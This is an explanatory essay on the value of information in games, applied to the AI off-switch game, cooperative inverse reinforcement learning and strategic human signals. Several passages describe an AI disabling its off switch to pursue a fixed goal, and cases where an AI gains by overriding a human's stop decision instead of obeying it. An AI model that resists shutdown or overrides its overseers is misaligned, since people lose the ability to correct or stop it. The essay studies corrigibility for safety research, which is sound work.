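# When information from a strategic human can hurt an AI: the value of information in games and the off switch

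## The off-switch game and the value of information

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is a decision-maker's expected payoff with it minus their expected payoff without it. Free information never has negative value for someone choosing alone, because they can ignore it. It can have negative value when there are several players, because others may change their behaviour once they know what a player has learned, and whoever supplies the information may slant it to serve their own aims.

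The difference matters for a proposal in AI safety to preserve people's ability to switch an AI off by building it to serve human preferences while being unsure what they are. Such an AI has a reason to let people stop it, since a stop signal (the human's decision to switch it off or reject its proposal) is evidence that it was about to do something they would dislike. The argument treats the human's decision as free information. But a strategic human chooses the signal for what it will make the AI do, whether to help the AI or to steer it, and people dispute how much of the argument still holds in that case.

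### The rules of the game

The model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which starts from a worry about machines with fixed goals. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch because, as co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Earlier work tried to build a tolerance for shutdown into the machine's goal, but at best it made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

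The game has one human, one AI and one possible action, which is worth some amount U to the human. U may be negative. The AI moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the human; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or stops it. The action yields U if it happens and 0 if it does not:

| The AI's move | Human would stop it | Human would allow it |
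|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the human's payoff. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. A game with a shared payoff that the AI is unsure about is called an assistance game. Deferring means that the AI proposes the action and must then obey the human's decision to allow or stop it.

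Waiting helps the AI only because the human's decision depends on U, so a refusal tends to go with a bad action. Suppose instead that the switch let the action through with a fixed probability p, whatever U is. Waiting would then be worth p × m, where m is the AI's average estimate of U. The AI could get at least that much immediately by choosing the better of acting, which is worth m, and switching itself off, which is worth 0, so it would have no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows the action exactly when U is zero or more, the AI never does worse by deferring. They call the reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information".

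*The Off-Switch Game* deliberately uses a simple model. For instance, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U, and the paper concedes that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide what to do. Later models, such as *The Oversight Game* (2025), add features like repeated rounds and a penalty for asking, and still contain the original game as a special case.

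### Free information for a single decision-maker

The theorem behind the analogy is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a 1967 note. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use the probability based on more evidence when one based on less is also correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answer further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

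The theorem is that a rational agent never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. Let P(e) be the probability of observing e, and EU(a | e) the expected payoff of act a once the agent has observed e. Then the two plans are worth:

- choosing now: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)
- observing first: Σ P(e) × the maximum over a of EU(a | e)

Whatever it observes, the informed agent can still perform the act that is best without the observation, and it would then earn exactly what the uninformed agent earns. Choosing the best act for each observation cannot do worse than this in any single case, so it cannot do worse on average. The gain is zero only if one act is best after every possible observation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each American state will raise the national total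 at least as much as one that must pick a single regime for the whole country.

They illustrate the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum, which wins or loses the bettor $1, and a free tip beforehand. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of the races where the forecast is "win" and 30% of those where it is "lose". Red Rum then wins 55% of the time overall, so betting blind is worth 10 cents on average. A bettor who listens to the tip will bet only when the forecast is "win", and each of those bets is worth 60 cents on average. That happens half the time, so listening first is worth 30 cents and the tip itself is worth 20. The tip can still mislead, since one "win" forecast in five is wrong. The theorem concerns what the bettor should expect before hearing the tip, and a particular bettor may still regret asking for it.

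The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that if one can reproduce source B by adding randomness to source A, then A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem. Adding noise in this way is called garbling. Suppose the bettor hears the Red Rum tip over a bad line. Listening is worth 30 cents if the tip is clear and 17.5 cents if the line flips one forecast in four. If the line flips half of them, listening is worth 10 cents, the same as betting blind, so the tip is worthless, but no amount of noise can make its value negative. Conversely, if A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem, then B is a garbling of A. In 1951 Blackwell could show this converse only for two possible states of the world. Others extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed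 that limit. Garbling does not rank every pair of sources. If one tipster is good at spotting winners and another at spotting losers, neither tip may be a garbling of the other, and which is more useful then depends on the bet.

### What the theorem assumes

The observation must require no money or time, use up no other opportunity, and leave the world and the available options unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up. Similarly, if a reader is choosing between a crime novel and another book, learning who did it is free but spoils the novel.

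The agent must also revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then pick the act with the highest expected payoff, and know in advance that it will do both. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to act irrationally on it, may have good reason not to look. A subtler requirement is that the evidence must sort the possibilities into non-overlapping groups. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with sixty positions and an observer who can place the hand only to within one position either side. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even, though 53 is odd. A glance therefore always favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?", and an observer who looks first will pay 60 cents for a losing bet every time. The case is not decisive, because it depends on the contested idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have,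 but it does show that "always look first" is less obvious than it sounds.

The final condition is that nobody else responds to the fact that the agent is informed. In a puzzle from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a person must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the person would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that they wouldn't. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, they take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. After looking, they conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which by their earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, on which an act is judged only by what it causes.) The rain has no bearing on what is in the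 boxes, and looking lowers the expected payoff only because the predictor filled them according to whether she expected the person to look.

For the off switch, the assumptions to check are that the AI's options stay the same and that no one else reacts. An AI that defers gives up the option of overriding the human's answer, and the human is a player with their own reasons for giving it.

### Adding other players

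A description of a game with several players must include its information structure, which specifies what each player observes in each state of the world. In the off-switch game, the human observes U and the AI observes only the human's decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a different structure, in which only the human knows how much she values each outcome and only the AI knows whether the action it proposes is hazardous. For example, a warehouse robot may have sensed a failing shelf bracket that the operator cannot see.

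The usual prediction is that players will play an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Changing the information structure changes the game, and with it the equilibrium. The proof of Good's theorem then fails because, although an informed player can still act as it would have uninformed, the other players may act differently.

How much this matters depends on the payoffs. In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same amount. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests of strategic ability in AI models, uses the cooperative card game Hanabi as an example. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Between these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Most situations involve at least some shared interest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) illustrates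 this with a standard catalogue of two-player games, the vast majority of which are common-interest or mixed-motive. The off-switch game is a common-payoff game by construction, but it is much less clear whether a real human and a real AI would be playing one.

### Three meanings of "worth less than nothing"

Arguments about whether a human's signal can hurt an AI often confuse three different losses. A person can consistently believe that one occurs and deny the others, and some of the apparent disagreement disappears once each side says which loss it means.

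**A player's equilibrium payoff can fall when it learns more.** *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes an example from Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999). Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, then Player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Player 2 does best to name the opposite colour, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. Each also gets $2 if only Player 1 sees the card and Player 2 knows this, because Player 2 will then copy Player 1's guess. Player 1 could promise to ignore the card and guess at random, but Player 2 would have no reason to believe it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of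 information*, objects that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games, an objection that depends on what the other player knows.

**A message arrives so distorted that it is useless.** Here the sender and receiver want different things. Suppose the Red Rum tipster wants people to stay away from the horse, and so forecasts "lose" before every race. A bettor who understands this learns nothing, bets anyway and expects the same 10 cents as before. The tip is worth zero, compared with 20 cents for an honest one. Its value would be negative only for a bettor who believed the forecast, didn't bet and gave up the expected 10 cents. That bettor would violate Good's assumption about updating by Bayes' rule. So distortion alone can destroy a signal's value but cannot make it negative for a receiver who recognizes the distortion and is free to ignore the signal.

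**Obeying the human's decision can be worse than acting alone.** The clearest case is in Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), which adapts an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking therefore has an expected payoff of 40. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she prefers, whether through noise on the line, self-deception or strategy. If Rob must obey the answer, its expected payoff falls to 39.68. If Rob could hear the answer and then decide for itself, its expected payoff would still be 40, because it is confident enough to book whatever she says. So the answer is worth nothing to Rob, and having to obey it lowers the expected payoff by 0.32. Good's theorem covers only the case where Rob can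 decide for itself, because having to obey takes away the option of booking after a no.

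## The case that a human's signal cannot hurt an AI that shares the human's goal

Rob lost 0.32 by obeying Alice because her answer was occasionally wrong about what she wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell developed the optimistic position at Berkeley for the case where the human's answer is right. If she allows good actions and stops bad ones, an AI that aims at her payoff can never expect to lose by deferring to her. She also has no motive to mislead it, because any loss to the AI is an equal loss to her. If she chooses her signals for their effect on the AI, she will choose ones that help it serve her.

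### The incentive to defer

Let p(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the AI's incentive to defer, Δ, as the expected payoff from deferring minus the expected payoff from the better of its two alternatives:

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E stands for an average over the AI's beliefs about U. The first term counts U only in so far as the human lets the action through. The second is what the AI can get without her. So Δ is the smaller of these two differences:

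- deferring compared with acting at once: E[−U × (1 − p(U))]
- deferring compared with switching off: E[U × p(U)]

A rational human in this model allows the action exactly when U is zero or more, so p(U) is always 1 or 0. The first difference is then the expected harm that her veto prevents, which is the probability that the action is bad multiplied by its average harm when bad. The second is the expected benefit that the AI would lose by switching itself off, which is the probability that the action is good multiplied by its average benefit when good. Neither can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, both differences are above zero and deferring is strictly best.

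In Russell's original version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Neth works through this case and the more confident one, in which the range is −10 to 90. Alice answers truthfully in both:

| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Ask and obey | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.5 |

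In the first case Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. The gain of 8 comes entirely from her refusals, which happen 40% of the time and save her an average of 20 each. In the second case she refuses only 10% of the time and saves an average of 5 per refusal, so asking gains 0.5.

Rob's confidence therefore shrinks his incentive to ask but doesn't remove it, as long as he leaves some chance that Alice would dislike the hotel. But the gain from asking is only 0.5. Rob should book without asking if the time or annoyance of being asked outweighed that gain for Alice, and a 2% rate of wrong answers was enough to turn the gain into a loss. If Rob were certain that she would like the hotel, asking would gain nothing, and any chance of a mistaken refusal would make it worse than booking.

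The calculation also shows why having to obey does no harm here, even though Good's theorem doesn't cover that constraint. If Rob could hear a truthful answer and then decide freely, Rob would book after a yes, knowing that U is at least zero, and wouldn't book after a no, knowing that U is negative. Obedience requires the same choices, so Rob loses nothing by promising to obey.

Making an AI less sure of human preferences than its evidence warrants gives it more incentive to defer but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the AI receives a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so deference comes without loss only if the doubt is warranted. The loss from extra doubt was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from, because an AI that knows little about what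 people want is bad at choosing what to propose.

Russell states the result strongly in slides from a talk, posted on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019). The slides present as theorems that a "robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off" and that the robot is "provably beneficial", but both claims depend on the conditions above. A designer could also get an AI to accept shutdown by rewarding it directly for doing so. The theorem shows that an uncertain AI can have a reason to accept shutdown without that reward, because its goal is to serve the human.

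### Why the human would answer truthfully

The theorem requires a human who allows the action exactly when it is good for her. In the off-switch game, a strategic human would do this anyway, so the theorem doesn't depend on her being naive. Once the AI has proposed the action and must obey her answer, both players get U if she says yes and 0 if she says no. If she cares only about the effect of her answer, she will say yes when U is positive and no when it is negative. She has no later move to influence and cannot gain an advantage over the AI.

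If the payoffs really are the same, this leaves much less reason to worry about strategic signals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), makes the case for assuming that they are. Economists have long studied how an employer can get an employee to act in the employer's interest, which is difficult because employees have desires of their own. The paper argues that an artificial agent starts with no such desires. An agent's goals go wrong because its designers cannot write down the right ones; if they could, they would program them in. The paper's remedy is to give the AI the fixed aim of maximizing the human's payoff and let it learn what that payoff is.

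The argument is good, but it assumes that designers can give an AI the general aim of serving someone even though they can't specify what serving her involves. If training produces an AI with some other aim, the theorem doesn't apply, however uncertain the AI is about human preferences.

### More information for a team

The off-switch game has one proposal and one answer, but real cooperation involves many observations on both sides. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) extends the claim that information cannot hurt to such cases. Its players share a payoff and receive different, noisy signals about the state of the world before they act. The paper ranks one information structure above another if the highest payoff the players can reach is at least as high under the first, and it determines when this holds.

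The main argument is that a team can agree to ignore what it learns. If the players get better information, each can make their own observation as vague as before, and together they can follow the best joint plan they had with the poorer information. That plan earns exactly what it used to, so they will switch to one that uses the extra detail only if it earns more. The best achievable payoff therefore cannot fall.

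The theorem requires that the players could do the blurring themselves, either separately or using a shared coin toss that is independent of the state of the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to off-switch games where the AI may know things the human does not, and shows that it fails without this condition. Noise that mixes the two players' observations can pass one player something only the other knew, so it can help the team even though it seems to degrade the team's information. The paper also proves that letting the players send more messages never lowers their best payoff, because they can leave the new messages unused.

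Unlike the players in the card-guessing game, teammates can trust each other to keep an agreement to ignore information. If their best joint plan includes ignoring some observation, anyone who broke the agreement would lower everyone's payoff, including their own. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) make the same distinction in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*. They note that a player's ability to ignore information proves that the information has non-negative value in teams, but not in games generally. They also extend the theorem for teams from two players to any finite number.

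### A team can still coordinate badly

The theorem concerns the best joint plan. A common-payoff game can have other equilibria that are much worse, and better information can create new ones. Suppose two friends who cannot contact each other must each go to either the museum or the park. Rain and dry weather are equally likely. On a dry day all that matters is that they meet, preferably at the museum, while on a wet day anyone in the park gets soaked. Both friends receive the same payoff:

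| Where they go | Dry | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the museum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One to each | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both to the park | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If neither friend has seen a forecast, only the average payoffs matter. Each does better at the museum wherever the other goes, so both go there and get 4. If both see an accurate forecast, going to the museum every time is still an equilibrium, but so is going to the museum when it rains and to the park when it's dry. On a dry day, a friend who expects the other to be in the park gets 1 by going there and 0 by going to the museum alone, so neither gains by switching alone. Their average payoff in this second equilibrium is 2.5. The forecast hasn't lowered the best they can do, but they can now end up worse off than they were without it.

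The basic off-switch game avoids this trap because Alice moves last and knows U, so her best answer doesn't depend on a guess about Rob. If Rob could disregard her answer, the trap would return. Suppose U runs from −40 to 60 and Rob expects Alice to click "yes" without reading the proposal. Rob then books no matter what she clicks, so Alice has no reason to read it, and they earn 10 on average instead of 18. Neither can do better by changing alone, even though they share a goal and can communicate.

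A shared goal guarantees that a good way of using the signal exists, but the human and the AI still have to find it. Optimists reply that a human with the same payoff as the AI has every reason to make her behaviour easy to learn from.

### Strategic humans as teachers

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. The standard methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that people often adapt their behaviour to be more informative when they know that someone is watching. He added that communicating a goal to an AI makes sense only if people consider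 how their actions will affect what it does later. On this view, strategic behaviour is necessary for successful communication, whereas in the worry about the off switch it is a threat.

The paper describes an assistance game played over a series of moves. The rules don't directly reward teaching or learning, but the human still has reason to teach and the AI to learn, because both gain when the AI understands the human better.

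In a small example, a paperclip is worth θ to Alice and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only she knows θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, they are worth 1.00. The robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on her turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

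The same calculation gives her whole strategy. Making one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, while making two paperclips leads to 92θ and making two staples to 92 × (1 − θ). One of each is best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, which almost never happens, so in practice the robot would see only two signals. The robot learns more from the strategic human, who uses all three. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because θ falls in the middle range about 11% of the time.

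Choosing one of each when θ is 0.49 slightly misreports which item Alice would rather have, but it is still the more helpful signal because the robot needs to know how strong her preference is. A stop signal can work in the same way if an AI will generalize from it. Suppose tonight's hotel room is on sale and worth 1 to Alice, and Rob will take a yes as a reason to book the same room on ten later nights at full price, when each booking would be worth −2. Alice should refuse, even though this breaks the rule that she allows every action with a positive U. Her refusal lowers both players' payoff by 1 if we count only tonight, but raises it by 19 over all eleven nights. A strategic signal can thus be misleading about the action in question and still raise the payoff of an AI that shares the human's goal.

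Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid where some areas were more rewarding than others. The robot watched, inferred the rewards, and then acted on its own from a random starting point. In one condition, the human collected as much reward as possible. In the other, she gave up some reward to give the robot a better picture of the whole grid. In the paper's illustrated example, the reward-seeking human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teaching human visited both good areas.

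The experiment tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, with rewards that depended on either 3 or 10 features of the grid. The main measure was how much reward the robot lost by acting on the rewards it inferred instead of the true ones. Two other measures compared the inferred rewards with the true rewards, and the behaviour each would produce. Teaching did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < .0001 for each), and its advantage on the latter two was larger with 3 features than with 10.

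Those statistics show that the advantage was consistent, but give little indication of its size. More importantly, both players were programs, and the teacher's path was designed around the robot's learning method. The experiment shows that a well-informed teacher can benefit from teaching, but it doesn't test whether real people would teach this well.

A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Teaching worked best when the robot expected her to be fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that thinks she moves at random learns nothing from her path. If it thinks she always moves perfectly, many different preferences would lead to the same path, so she can't show which she has.

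The small games leave open whether the human would still teach in more complicated ones, where the best joint plan is very hard to compute. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponentially faster method, which works because the human in these games already knows everything relevant. The method also let them drop the assumption that she is perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught, and the robot interpreted her behaviour as teaching and earned more for her as a result.

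These solutions describe what the two players could achieve if they settled on a joint plan before the human learned her preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concedes that nobody can program a person to follow her half of such a plan, but suggests that the solutions might help train people to teach better. Hadfield-Menell similarly told Filan that biology, training and upbringing limit what people can convey. He also said that building the AI systems of the time as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because their methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were too weak. He valued the games mainly as a way to analyse what a safe interaction would require.

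## The case that being informed can lower a player's payoff

Unlike teammates, players with different payoffs may gain by breaking a promise to ignore what they learn, and the other players will expect them to break it. Learning more can therefore lower a player's payoff, even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody lies.

### Guessing the colour of a card

The card-guessing game comes from Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*. Player 2 guesses after hearing Player 1, matching guesses earn $2 each, and a lone correct guess earns $6. The outcome depends on who has seen the card beforehand, which both players know:

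| Who has seen the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| Both players | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Only Player 1 | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Only Player 2 | $1 | $4 | $5 |

When nobody has seen the card, Player 2 contradicts Player 1's guess. But if only Player 1 has seen it, Player 2 copies the guess, because otherwise Player 1 could name the true colour and collect $6 every time.

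If only Player 2 has seen the colour, Player 1 has to guess. Half the time the guess is right and both players get $2. The other half of the time, Player 2 names the true colour and gets the whole $6. Player 2 therefore averages $4 and Player 1 averages $1.

Seeing the card costs Player 1 a dollar but earns Player 2 a dollar. Player 2 moves last, so Player 2 can react to what Player 1 knows, and nobody can react to how Player 2 uses the knowledge.

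Knowing the colour also doesn't raise the players' combined payoff; it only helps each of them compete for the money. Together they get $6 when they disagree and $4 when they agree, and they already disagree every time when neither has seen the card.

Knowing all this wouldn't necessarily help them avoid the loss. Suppose each player could openly choose whether to look. Both would do better if neither looked than if both did. But if Player 1 doesn't look, Player 2 gets $1 more by looking, and if Player 2 looks, Player 1 gets $2 by looking too, instead of $1. So both look, and they get $2 each.

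### Watching a rival's output

A player can also lose by observing another player's move. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) introduces the subject with the standard example, in which two firms make the same product and each must decide how much to make. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is the firms' total output.

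A firm that makes y units when its rival makes x earns y × (12 − x − y), so if it expects its rival to make x units, its best choice is y = (12 − x)/2. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, which is the best reply to the other's 4. The price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now let one firm, the follower, see how much the other, the leader, makes before choosing its own output. The leader knows that if it makes x units, the follower will make (12 − x)/2. The leader's profit is then x × (12 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 6.

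| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower can't see | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Follower can see | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

The follower has learned something true and relevant and responded optimally, yet its profit has fallen from 16 to 9.

The follower would do better if it could convince the leader that it would make 4 units no matter what it saw. The leader's best choice would then be 4, and both would earn 16 again. But if the leader makes 6 anyway, the follower earns 8 by sticking to 4 and 9 by cutting back to 3. The leader knows the follower will cut back, so the threat doesn't work. As Bertschinger and colleagues put it, the follower "cannot credibly ignore" what it sees.

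Good's theorem, that free information never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected payoff, still holds for the follower when the leader's output is fixed. If the leader makes 6 units whatever happens, seeing this raises the follower's payoff from 8 to 9. But the leader makes 6 units instead of 4 only because the follower can see its output, and that increase lowers the follower's payoff by 8. Overall, being able to see the leader's output lowers the follower's payoff by 7.

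We can split Player 1's loss in the card game in the same way. If Player 2 had kept contradicting, seeing the card would have raised Player 1's payoff from $3 to $6. Player 2's switch to copying then lowers it from $6 to $2. In both games the informed player uses the information well, but loses because another player knows it will respond to what it learns and changes their behaviour accordingly. A leader that didn't know it was being watched would still make 4 units, which is closely related to Neyman's objection to such examples.

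### News that arrives too early

Information can also hurt people who aren't trying to outguess each other. *Chapter 2 Information Slides* (2014), a set of lecture slides on game theory, gives the example of two employees, Smith and Jones, who know that their employer will fire one of them at random and promote the other. The fired employee will end up with 0 and the promoted one with 100. Smith and Jones are both risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, so they agree that whoever is promoted will pay the other 50.

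If an outsider offers to tell them the result before they sign this agreement, they "should cover their ears and refuse to listen". Once they know who will get the promotion, that person has no reason to sign. Their average wealth is 50 either way, but if they hear the result early, each has an even chance of ending up with nothing.

Suppose each of them values wealth w at √w. The insured 50 is then worth about 7.1, while the uninsured gamble is worth half of √100, or 5, the same as having 25 for sure. Each would therefore pay up to 25 of their insured 50 to keep the outsider quiet.

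Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer imagines people who trade claims to next year's corn before they know how good the harvest will be. If they are risk-averse and some depend more than others on a particular kind of weather, they would pay someone who knew the weather not to reveal it until they had finished trading.

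The effect arises only when people have different risks to share. In Hirshleifer's main numerical example, everyone is identical. Each person has 100 units of corn now, with a 60% chance of having 200 next year and a 40% chance of having 80, and nobody can store any. If everybody learns next year's harvest early, prices change but each person still consumes their own corn, so the news is worth nothing.

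If only one person learns that the harvest will be good, they can sell their claim to 80 units in a bad year, which only they know is worthless, and use the money to buy another 133 units for the good year. Their profit comes entirely at other people's expense. So information that is worth nothing to the group can be worth a great deal to one member, who may spend real resources to get it.

Two changes to the story can remove the harm. The first is for Smith and Jones to sign their agreement before the news arrives, so that it still holds afterwards. Hirshleifer thinks this timing is more realistic, since people trade continually and news rarely reaches them before they can insure. The second is to let people put the information to use. In a later version of the corn example, each person can give up one unit now to grow an extra 2.5 units next year, but must decide whether to prepare for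 the good harvest or the bad one. Early public news lets everyone prepare for the right one, and this gain may exceed any loss of insurance.

Hatchondo gives some evidence that people avoid information for this kind of reason. In a survey of people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% declined a free test for the gene mutation responsible. The possible loss of health insurance was only one of their reasons, so the 57% doesn't measure the Hirshleifer effect alone.

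Financial markets provide a second piece of evidence. Researchers found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve, but not before two surprise rate cuts in 2001. If some of the usual trading is insurance, the surprise cuts came before people could buy it. But in Hatchondo's own model, better information can also help people insure each other. They may fail to do so when they disagree about the odds, and better information can bring their beliefs closer together.

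The firm that watches its rival loses because the rival exploits its predictable response, and it would be safe if the rival didn't know it was being watched. Smith and Jones lose without anyone exploiting them, because they can no longer share a risk once they know how it has turned out. An agreement to share the risk, made before they find out, protects them.

### When everyone gains from more information

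Bassan and colleagues prove a theorem about when such losses are impossible. The theorem concerns feasible payoff profiles. A payoff profile lists each player's expected payoff, and it is feasible if the players could reach it with the information they have. A feasible profile is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible profile gives one player more without giving another less.

Suppose that, with the better information, there is exactly one Pareto-optimal profile, u. Every player then gets at least as much in u as in any other feasible profile. The theorem has two parts:

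- Some equilibrium of the game with the better information gives the players u.
- If we make the information coarser, so that players can no longer tell apart some states of the world that they could distinguish before, no equilibrium gives any player more than they get in u.

No player can gain by abandoning a plan that yields u, because no feasible outcome gives that player more. Players with fine information can still follow any plan they could follow with coarse information, so coarse information cannot make anything better than u feasible.

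All common-payoff games meet the condition, because the outcome that is best for one player is best for all. Games without a common payoff can meet it too. Suppose the feasible outcomes are worth (5, 5), (3, 1) and (1, 3) to two players. They disagree about which of the last two is better, but the theorem still applies because both like the first one best. A human and an AI could therefore disagree about many inferior outcomes and still meet the condition, as long as the same outcome was best for both.

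The theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. The two friends choosing between the museum and the park share a payoff, but better information still gave them a new way to coordinate badly.

Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose any convex polyhedron of payoff profiles (a solid region with flat sides and no dents) contains more than one Pareto-optimal profile. Then there is a game whose feasible payoffs, together with all their averages, fill exactly that region, and in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with coarser information to every equilibrium with finer information.

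When no outcome is best for every player, the shape of the feasible payoffs alone can't rule out harm from being informed. A game with that shape may still be harmless, depending on who moves when and who knows what.

Zero-sum games show how much those details matter. The players' interests are directly opposed, so every feasible profile is Pareto-optimal, yet a player who alone learns more can never lose by it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove this for a broad class of zero-sum games with infinitely many possible observations and actions. A player's equilibrium payoff in such a game is the most the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Information can't reduce that guarantee, because the player can ignore it. The follower in the duopoly had no such guarantee. Its original profit of 16 depended on the leader making only 4 units, which the leader did only because it was profitable.

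An opponent's reaction can still remove much of the gain. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, Young and Belmonte (2020) study games where one player can pay an "oracle" for a chance to learn the other's choice. In one of their games, A and B each pick option 1 or option 2. B pays A $1 if both pick option 1, $2 if both pick option 2, and nothing if they differ. Without the oracle, each picks option 1 two-thirds of the time and A earns 67 cents on average.

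Suppose A could always see B's choice for free. If B didn't change its behavior, A would earn $1.33. But B would switch to always choosing option 1, because it loses less if caught there, and A would earn $1. B's reaction halves A's gain from the information. Young and Belmonte find the same kind of retreat when A has to pay for information. Over some ranges of the price, a lower price leads A to buy more information, while over others it leads B to abandon the riskier options.

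But information can lower a player's payoff if the opponent learns it too. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a zero-sum example, retold here as hide-and-seek. A hider puts a dollar in one of two boxes. A seeker then tries to open one box and keeps the dollar if it opens and the dollar is inside. The left box always opens, but the right box's lid sticks on half of all days.

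| Who knows whether the lid sticks today | Seeker's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 33 cents |
| Only the seeker | 50 cents |
| Both | 25 cents |

When both know, the hider uses the right box whenever the lid sticks, and the seeker gets nothing on those days. On the other days they play an even game worth 50 cents, so the seeker averages 25 cents overall. The seeker therefore gains 17 cents if only the seeker learns about the lid, but loses 8 cents from a public announcement because the hider learns about it too.

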